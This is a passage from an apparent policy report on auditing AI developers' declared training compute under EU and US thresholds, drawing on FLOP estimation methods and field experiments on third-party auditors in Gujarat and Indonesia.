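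Developers could move reported hours between large categories of use. Kumar and Manning assume that only 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments, answering users and other work. If the cap were a percentage of past use, developers would also want to overstate their research in the base year.

A threshold tied to the industry's largest training run would give the developer of that run a reason to exaggerate its compute too. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If the leading developer declared 6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26, the cut-off would rise from 4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, and the rule might no longer cover some of its own smaller models.

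Investors and customers can reward a developer for overstating its compute, because a high total suggests that it has the chips to compete, or for understating it, because a low total suggests that it has better engineers. Markets can react strongly to a low figure even when it is true, as they did with DeepSeek's V3 model. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek put the official training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The report stated that this sum excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors feared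 that AI would need fewer chips.

There is no evidence that DeepSeek falsified the number, and an auditor who compared it with the company's logs might have confirmed it. Readers did not know how much compute DeepSeek had used before the final run. A developer that wants to look efficient can publish an accurate total for one run and let others draw the wrong conclusion.

### Lawful ways to a smaller number

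Developers can also lower their declared compute by leaving out work that the rules do not clearly cover. *Measuring Training Compute*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, gives advice on counting compute. The table compares it with the European Commission's guidelines (2025).

| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
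| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Leave out if they contributed only lessons for the staff | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | No separate rule |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Leave out | No separate rule |
| Generating synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | No separate rule |
| Training reward models | Leave out | No separate rule |
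| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Tolerance | 30% error in the estimate | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Synthetic data is training material written by another model. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning so the main model learns which to prefer.

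The Forum argues that compute should count if it contributes to the finished model. This would exclude discarded branches, which add nothing explicit to that model, and repeated calculations, which save memory without making the model more capable. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each model in a period such as six months, because testing and reporting on every variant would be expensive and regulators would learn little more from it.

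Others would count the compute that made the model capable. Erben and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly updates a deployed model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies, so that new techniques count by default. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, goes further and criticizes rules for usually ignoring the compute behind teacher models and reward models. A student model's abilities depend largely on its teacher model, and the quality of a reward model determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training budget, though Epoch calls this an extreme case.

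Neither approach settles whether to count compute spent on samples or models that the developer then discards. The Commission wants a developer that generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best 10 to count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the best one could argue that the other nine were only experiments its staff learnt from. By the Commission's reasoning about samples, all ten should count. The declared total could differ by a factor of ten depending on the interpretation, and the same guidelines could be cited for either.

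Distillation saves the most compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it for internal use. It then uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model, including generating the training data, and releases only the student. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company does not have to notify the Commission about it. Counting the teacher's compute would bring the total to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company might have to notify the Commission about the teacher separately, because the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, but the company could plausibly argue that training a student is not one of them.

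New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such clause and counts the same stages of training as California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

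Fine-tuning used to offer a similar escape. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model to just below a threshold and then improve it with further training that the law might not count. The EU's final guidelines largely prevent this. Orrick explains that under the Commission's draft, a developer's own modifications could create a new model, but the final version treats all of the developer's later training as part of the same model. Developers can still move computation from training to use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that letting a model do 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 99% of its training compute, and none of that extra computation counts towards a threshold.

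A large company with a strong teacher model thus has little need to lie, since it can lawfully reduce the figure by more than it could plausibly hide. An auditor who checked the student's total against the logs would pass it. Lying is more tempting for a smaller company that has no teacher and has made one big run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its maximum fine may be only €15 million, which in the last section's example could not deter a lie even if an audit were certain.

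### What holds developers back

American penalties are weaker still. California's legislators amended SB 53 to cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly (2025). New York's bill sets penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the fine is $1 million and auditors catch 60% of false figures, even auditing every developer would deter misreporting only when the developer stands to gain less than $600,000. Large developers in New York must also file a statement of their owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*.

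A false compute total may not break the American rules against false statements. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Compute is not one of those subjects, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The developer would instead be breaking the law by not producing the required framework or report, if someone could prove that it had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

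Employees could supply that proof, since many of them see the logs of a run this size, but they may have nothing unlawful to report if the developer's accounting is lenient rather than false. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employee reports made under the law's whistleblower provisions. This will give a first rough idea of how often staff complain, though probably not of how many complaints concern compute.

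Even without seeing any logs, outsiders can limit how far a developer can understate its compute. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched public rankings for those that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed that amount. A developer that declares far less compute than its model's scores imply will attract attention. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can then alert the Commission, which may designate the model. Companies that build on a model can also lodge complaints about its developer. But high scores are only circumstantial evidence, because a developer can always claim that it has found a better method. Epoch and its co-authors note that OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

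Publicly traded companies can also face penalties under United States securities law for false statements that a reasonable investor would consider important, and shareholders can sue over them. This discourages companies from exaggerating their chip capacity or training costs, which affect the share price. It does much less to discourage a company from reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a confidential filing instead of the true 1.2 × 10^25, because few investors would value the company differently if they knew.

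No proven case of a developer giving a regulator a false compute figure is publicly known. This is weak evidence of honesty because the federal reporting duty lasted little more than a year, EU notifications are confidential, the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and the two American states do not ask for a figure. The rate of misreporting without audits, q0, could be zero or substantial.

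### Testing for a pile-up below the threshold

Economists can find misreporting in tax data without auditing anyone. If a tax jumps at a certain income, they look for bunching, an unusually large number of people who declare slightly less than that amount. The same test could work for compute.

The analyst sorts the declared totals into bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, then fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve predicts how many models would fall just below and just above the threshold if it had no effect. An excess just below the threshold, with a matching shortage just above it, suggests that developers have adjusted their figures or their models.

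When there are few models, several can fall just below a threshold by chance. The April 2025 counts imply about 28 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If models were as dense just below the EU threshold, about four would lie between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25. An analyst would need to find at least nine there to reject chance at the usual 5% level. The test becomes more sensitive as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2028 put roughly 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26. If these were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 13 would fall between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26, and finding 20 there would suggest bunching below the American threshold.

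The main obstacle is a lack of reliable compute figures. Developers do not notify the Commission about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates are too rough to show whether a model is just above or just below that line. The Commission could request the technical documentation of smaller models, but the open-source exemption would leave gaps. California could make the test easier. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

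A pile-up would not prove that anyone had lied, since some developers may have trained a smaller model to avoid the duties, which is legal, and others may have counted leniently. Test scores could help to separate these groups, because a model that used less compute should on average perform like others of its size. A liar might also avoid the suspicious band by declaring 6 × 10^24. But an auditor could start with the companies in the pile-up and check a few at random against their logs to estimate how many of the figures were false.

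## How accurately an auditor can measure training compute

An auditor who visits a company in that group has to recalculate its total training compute from records, then decide whether any gap between the auditor's figure and the company's is a lie or ordinary error. The auditor relies mainly on the two calculations mentioned earlier, one from the model and its training data and one from the chips. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described both as ways to estimate the compute of deep learning models, and Erben and colleagues want the EU to make developers report both.

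### Two formulas and one model

The first formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. *UberWeb* (February 2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still called this the standard approximation.

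Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. It never reaches 100%, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. If all of them ran for 80 days at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than the first formula gives.

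Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to know from outside. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. An auditor who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, can therefore only narrow training compute to a threefold range, which in this example is 2.3 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first formula is not exact either, because it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but around 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first formula's estimate was only about 6% too low.

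The two formulas can also agree because much the same information goes into both. Meta trained an earlier model, LLaMA 65B, on 1.4 trillion tokens with 2,048 A100 chips in about 21 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts chip utilisation at 49.46%, calculated from the model's size and the number of tokens it processed per second. With that figure, the hardware formula gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the parameter formula 5.5 × 10^23, a difference of only 5%. The auditor has a real cross-check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the activity counters on the chips.

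### Honest errors

Counting the wrong parameters can cause an error much larger than 20%. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* counts only those 13 billion and arrives at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who counted all 400 billion would get 4.1 × 10^25, which is 31 times as much and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

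Differences in how operations are counted cause smaller errors. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak speed doubles or halves the result. Software that counts operations can introduce the same error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some programs count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip specifications usually count two. The formula supplied with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, uses a factor of 8 where the standard formula uses 6, because it assumes that the chips repeat part of the calculation to save memory. The European Commission excludes these repeats from the total. Including them adds a third, which by itself exceeds the Commission's 30% tolerance.

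An auditor who can see the model's design and agrees the conventions in advance should avoid most of these errors. Erben and colleagues show a comparison of the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. The spread among the 23 models suggests that two estimates made honestly could occasionally differ by slightly more than a factor of 2.

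Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a company's hardware and parameter estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This test is lenient, because a company whose hardware estimate is four times its parameter estimate would pass, even though that gap is far larger than expected. Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators ask for a more detailed justification of each estimate. An auditor with access to the records could ask for this whenever the gap exceeds a factor of two.

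They also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the official figure. With the assumptions above, this gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate and can never be more than twice that estimate. That makes it an odd choice for a rule under which developers have a reason to underreport, so an auditor should look at the two estimates separately first.

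If Erben and colleagues had to choose one method, they would use the hardware formula, because developers consider a model's design and dataset size more sensitive than the hours its chips ran. Logs for each chip can be unwieldy, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers report averages instead. The failures hardly change the total compute. During Llama 3's training, chips failed about every three hours, which lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

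### Records the developer does not control

If the developer supplies every input to both formulas and lowers them all consistently, the two results will match and both will be wrong. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures can't expose such fraud, and that direct verification would require a public authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. An auditor without that access can still look for records that someone else keeps, much as tax authorities compare a person's return with the employer's report of wages.

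Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record usage for billing. These records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is good evidence of a large training run. An auditor can multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and a plausible utilisation rate, then compare the result with the developer's declared total.

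This gives an upper limit, because customers do not use every chip they have for training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used at most 16,000 of the 24,000 chips in its own cluster to pre-train the model, so an estimate based on the whole cluster would have been at least 50% too high. Cloud companies could narrow the range by sharing data on the traffic between chips, which they already collect to monitor performance.

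The check is less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and useless when the developer owns its data centres. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the data and submits them as proof. This would suit a third-party audit if the provider sent the records directly to the auditor. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer might still get round the check, but Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect workloads rearranged to avoid regulation.

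Electricity bills are also hard for a developer to falsify, but they are a less precise measure of compute. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating. If Meta's 2,048 servers drew that much for the assumed 80 days, they used about 33 gigawatt-hours. An auditor who assumed that the servers drew their rated power would conclude from the same bill that they ran for only 66 days. The bill also includes cooling and any other work in the building. Even for a single server, it is hard to estimate operations from energy use, because the energy needed to train one network varied fourfold with the settings. An auditor can use energy data to detect a developer hiding most of a large run, but not one understating its total by 20%.

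### A trial with power meters

Readings from the chips themselves may be more accurate. In a 2026 trial, a researcher tried to estimate training compute from outside signals, without looking at the code. The researcher used one workstation with two V100 chips, an Nvidia model several generations old. It ran 88 small training jobs with different model shapes and settings, each ten times. Software that tracks the size of every calculation supplied the true number of operations.

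The estimator calculated the number of operations by taking the energy the chips used, subtracting what they draw when idle, and dividing the rest by the energy used per operation. The researcher calibrated that last figure on a random two-thirds of the jobs and tested the estimator on the others, repeating the split 200 times. With power as the only input, the median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips to the same simple formula raised the median error to 15.1%. A small neural network using all three signals lowered it to 10.4%.

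The researcher then acted as a dishonest developer and designed jobs to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate method on honest jobs but also the easiest to mislead. One strategy also defeated the separate program that detects when a job starts and ends.

If an error of 41% carried over to real training, a run of 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP would look like one of 10^25. An auditor who wanted to be sure that a model was below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP could then clear it only if its training compute measured less than 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

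Nobody knows whether the error would be the same on a large cluster. Two chips in one machine have none of the long-distance network traffic, frequent failures or mixed workloads of a cluster with 16,000 or more. The 41% figure may be too pessimistic, because the jobs processed random tokens without producing a working model, and some of the misleading settings might have ruined a real one. But the same person attacked and defended the system, and a company with much more at stake might find better attacks. The power readings came from sensors on the chips, which a developer controls, rather than from separate meters. An auditor would also have to calibrate the estimator on the developer's own cluster, which would use expensive chip time.

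Half of the jobs had errors larger than the 10.4% median. The errors depend partly on the shape of the model, so they might not average out over a long run that trains a single model for months.

### Runs that nobody declared

All these methods start with a declared run. Ruling out undeclared runs is harder, because the auditor has to account for all of the company's chips, including rented ones.

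Undeclared training runs are harder to rule out at larger companies. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these would perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in about 20 hours and 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An auditor who accounted for 99% of a year's chip-hours could still miss four runs at that threshold. Ruling out even one would require accounting for about 99.8%. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier to check, since the missing 1% would amount to less than half of one such run.

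An auditor invited in by one company also can't detect companies that invited no auditor. Finding those is a job for governments, which could require chip makers to report big sales or cloud companies to identify their largest customers. A recent American rule takes this "know your customer" approach for a different purpose. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule, issued on 16 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that do not answer questions about their customers are treated as possible violators. At 40% of top speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the chip limit is low enough to include almost any cluster that could cross the EU threshold. But the rule does not cover data centres inside the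 United States, and it requires information about who the customers are rather than what they compute.

Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Shavit meant to cover both declared and undeclared training runs. Chips would log their own activity, inspectors would regularly read the logs, and governments would track chips from the factory onwards. The technology for this does not exist yet. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips support "confidential computing", which can prove certain facts about a computation without revealing its data, but so far only on a limited scale and for less sensitive work.

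### Auditing the division of chips

Accounting for nearly all of a company's chips is also the basis for checking how it divides them between uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable, so that outsiders can see whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any promise to slow down depends on such disclosures.

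The company first logs every job in a database, with the GPU-hours it used, who started it, the type of chip, and the code and data or the model involved. If a job starts other jobs, its entry has to link to them. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into those that contribute to capabilities and those that do not. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Dean and Larsen count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, and they estimate idle chips separately. In their example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% goes to other research, and 7% is idle.

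Next, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities group, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Sampling by compute makes large false labels hard to hide. If a fraction m of the compute in the sampled group is mislabelled, the probability that at least one of 30 draws hits it is 1 − (1 − m)^30. This is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but 45% if only a fiftieth is. If the auditor recognises a wrong label only 60% of the time, the 96% falls to 84%. A sample with no wrong labels is still compatible, at the usual 5% level, with up to about 10% of the group's compute being mislabelled.

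These 30 projects provide no evidence about research hours that a company has recorded as customer service. To detect those, an auditor could compare the hours logged as customer service with the number of tokens customers paid for.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They reached this figure by argument and did not measure it on a company's logs, so it is not directly comparable with the 10.4% from the power-meter trial. In the AI Futures Project blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

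The size of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company declares that 20% of its compute goes to capabilities research. If the error is 6% of the declared share, the true share is at most 21.2%. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be as high as 26%, which is 30% more than declared.

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, so two careful auditors could reach different figures for its share of compute from the same logs. A test may come soon, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own measure of how it allocates compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

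### How much precision is worth buying

For most models, a rough measurement of training compute is enough to show which regulatory thresholds they exceed. Training compute for Llama 3.1 405B comes to 3.8, 4.06 or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the method of measurement. All three figures are above the EU threshold and below the US one. Even if 3.8 × 10^25 were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, Meta's duties would stay the same.

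A check accurate to within a factor of two leaves doubt about whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its training compute is between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's medians put 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028. If those models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 25 of the 165 models above the threshold would be in doubt, and the check would confirm that the other 140 exceed it. A check accurate to within 10% would leave only three or four in doubt.

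Measurement error also affects the detection rate, d. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is 1.2 × 10^25. Suppose also that an auditor's desk estimate falls within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. To avoid accusing honest developers, the auditor objects only if the estimate is more than twice the declared figure. The auditor would then wrongly object to 2.5% of accurate declarations, but would detect this false one only 13% of the time. If the true total were 5 × 10^25, the auditor would detect the false declaration more than 99% of the time.

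A full audit that is accurate to within 10%, and flags any gap of more than 10%, has the same rate of false alarms and catches nearly every lie of either size. For the earlier example company with €40 billion in turnover and €30 million to gain, full audits would deter the smaller lie at an audit rate of 2.5%, while desk checks would need a rate of 20%. Desk checks are therefore the cheaper way to deter that lie if each one costs less than an eighth as much as a full audit. For the company with €2 billion in turnover, the fine is too small for desk checks to deter this lie at any audit rate, but full audits would deter it at a rate of 50%.

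The Commission's 30% margin reduces the value of precise measurement near the threshold. A declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin for any true total up to 1.17 × 10^25. An auditor who measures 1.2 × 10^25 with an error of 10% can show that the declared figure was too low, but not that it was outside the margin. The margin makes sense for a forecast made before training. If the Commission narrowed it for finished runs, a more expensive measurement would be more useful.

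## Field experiments on audits and auditors

An accurate measurement helps only if the auditor reports it. The earlier examples assumed that audits expose 60% of false figures, a rate that depends partly on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Economists have studied such arrangements in field experiments on factories, village roads and tax returns, randomly assigning the type of audit. Only one of the experiments below involved third-party auditors. The others tested checks by public authorities, but they are still relevant to deciding how often to audit and whom.

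### Auditors chosen by the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required heavily polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit firms had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them over a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years running. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

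Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the state's two largest cities. About half came under new rules for two years, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

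Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that were still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported. As discussed earlier, developers' reports could cluster below a compute threshold for innocent reasons. The back-checks ruled out such reasons for the plants, because the colleges' readings did not cluster below the limit.

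Across all the pollutants, the results were as follows.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference: false reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The table also allows a rough estimate of the detection rate, d. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they reported about 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. At the old rate, the example company with €40 billion in turnover and €30 million to gain would need to face a 7.1% chance of an audit to stay honest, while at the new rate 2.9% would be enough. The company with €2 billion in turnover would lie at any audit rate under the old rules, but a 58% audit rate would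 deter it under the new rules.

Honest audits cost about 54,000 rupees per plant, up from 24,000, assuming that remeasuring a fifth of the readings costs a fifth of an audit fee. But auditors also reported violations about twice as often, in 33.1% of readings instead of 15.5%, so the cost per reported violation rose by only about 5%.

### What made the auditors honest

The trial can't show which part of the reform was responsible, because every plant under the new rules received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts not to work on their own. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, because they would need plants to rehire them. And randomly assigned auditors would still do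 careless work if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules. The new rules therefore did not work only by bringing in better auditors.

The evidence that pay for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between readings) when this pay began in the second. But the researchers also drew new auditors for the plants then, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27, so pay may not explain the whole jump. Back-checks probably mattered too. An audit firm that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under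 the old rules, where it had not expected anyone to check.

An auditor in this scheme earned as much for correctly confirming that a plant was clean as for exposing a dirty one. This avoids the weakness of bounties in the model by Bova and colleagues, where good auditors have no income once companies comply. The back-checks also provide a way to discover missed violations, which Bova and colleagues assume exists in their preferred scheme.

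### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This result is less secure than the one on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

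The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, possibly because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants. A compute audit would probably have a similarly uneven effect, changing the behaviour of developers who expect the regulator to act on the result.

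The reform did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new rules submitted none, about the same as before. There are signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one. Third-party audits in the EU would similarly miss models below the compute threshold.

Duflo and colleagues also tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including back-checks, auditors' work and new pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 per plant in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these numbers "far from definitive" because they took the value of each unit of pollution from other sources and left out the equipment's running costs. At the estimated cost, the reform would be a net loss only if the benefit were overstated more than fivefold. The costs of auditing compute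 disclosures could be estimated in a similar way, but there is no accepted dollar value for the harm from a false FLOP count.

### More visits or better targets

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat alongside the first, using the regulator's own inspectors. The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments. The researchers guaranteed 481 of the plants one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. They chose the timing and the plants for these extra visits at random. The other 479 plants continued to receive the inspections the regulator chose to make.

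*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that doubling the number of pollution inspections raised plants' compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it thought dirtiest ten times a year.

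Duflo and colleagues then used the trial to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not measure this difference directly, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions about how plants respond. The simulations also showed that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

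This need not contradict the economic models that favour random audits, because several of them let the chance of an audit depend on what a company declares. An auditor of compute disclosures could look for signals such as a declared total just below a threshold, or test scores that look too good for the declared compute, while keeping some chance of auditing every developer. Suppose twenty developers with a turnover of €40 billion each claim to be below the threshold, eight of them look suspicious, and the auditor can afford four audits. Drawing three names from the eight and one from the other twelve gives suspicious developers a 37.5% chance of an audit and the rest 8.3%. Both exceed the 4.2% that deters a company of this size. Purely random selection would give every developer a 20% chance, but on average most of the audits would go to developers that had aroused no suspicion.

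Auditors can also use the random draw to estimate how much misreporting there is among developers that look innocent. An auditor who only follows suspicions learns nothing about these developers, and a developer that knows which signs trigger an audit can avoid showing them.

Together, the Gujarat trials suggest that a government with a limited budget should improve auditors' incentives before it pays for more audits. Better incentives changed what auditors reported and, to some extent, what plants did, while doubling the number of visits changed little. The comparison is only suggestive, because one trial involved private auditors and the other public inspectors.

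### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

Unlike those two trials, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested what happens when everyone expects an audit. It covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The national programme that paid for the roads already had controls meant to prevent theft. Village teams received the money in three instalments and had to account for it at an open meeting before receiving the second and third, and each project had a 4% chance of a government audit. According to the policy brief *Controlling Corruption*, Olken raised that chance to 100% in about half of the villages. These villages learned of the increase in advance.

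To measure theft, independent engineers estimated the materials, prices and wages for each road, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village had reported spending. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that 27.7% of the money was missing when the chance of an audit was 4%, and 19.2% when an audit was certain. Audits thus prevented nearly a third of the losses, even though many people considered the auditing agency corrupt.

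More than two-thirds of the losses remained. Some of this may be error in the engineers' estimates. For the rest, Becker's condition implies that many officials had more to gain from stealing than they expected to lose from an audit they knew was coming. They thought either that the auditors would miss the theft or that the penalty would be mild. Raising the audit rate can't fix this once it has reached 100%.

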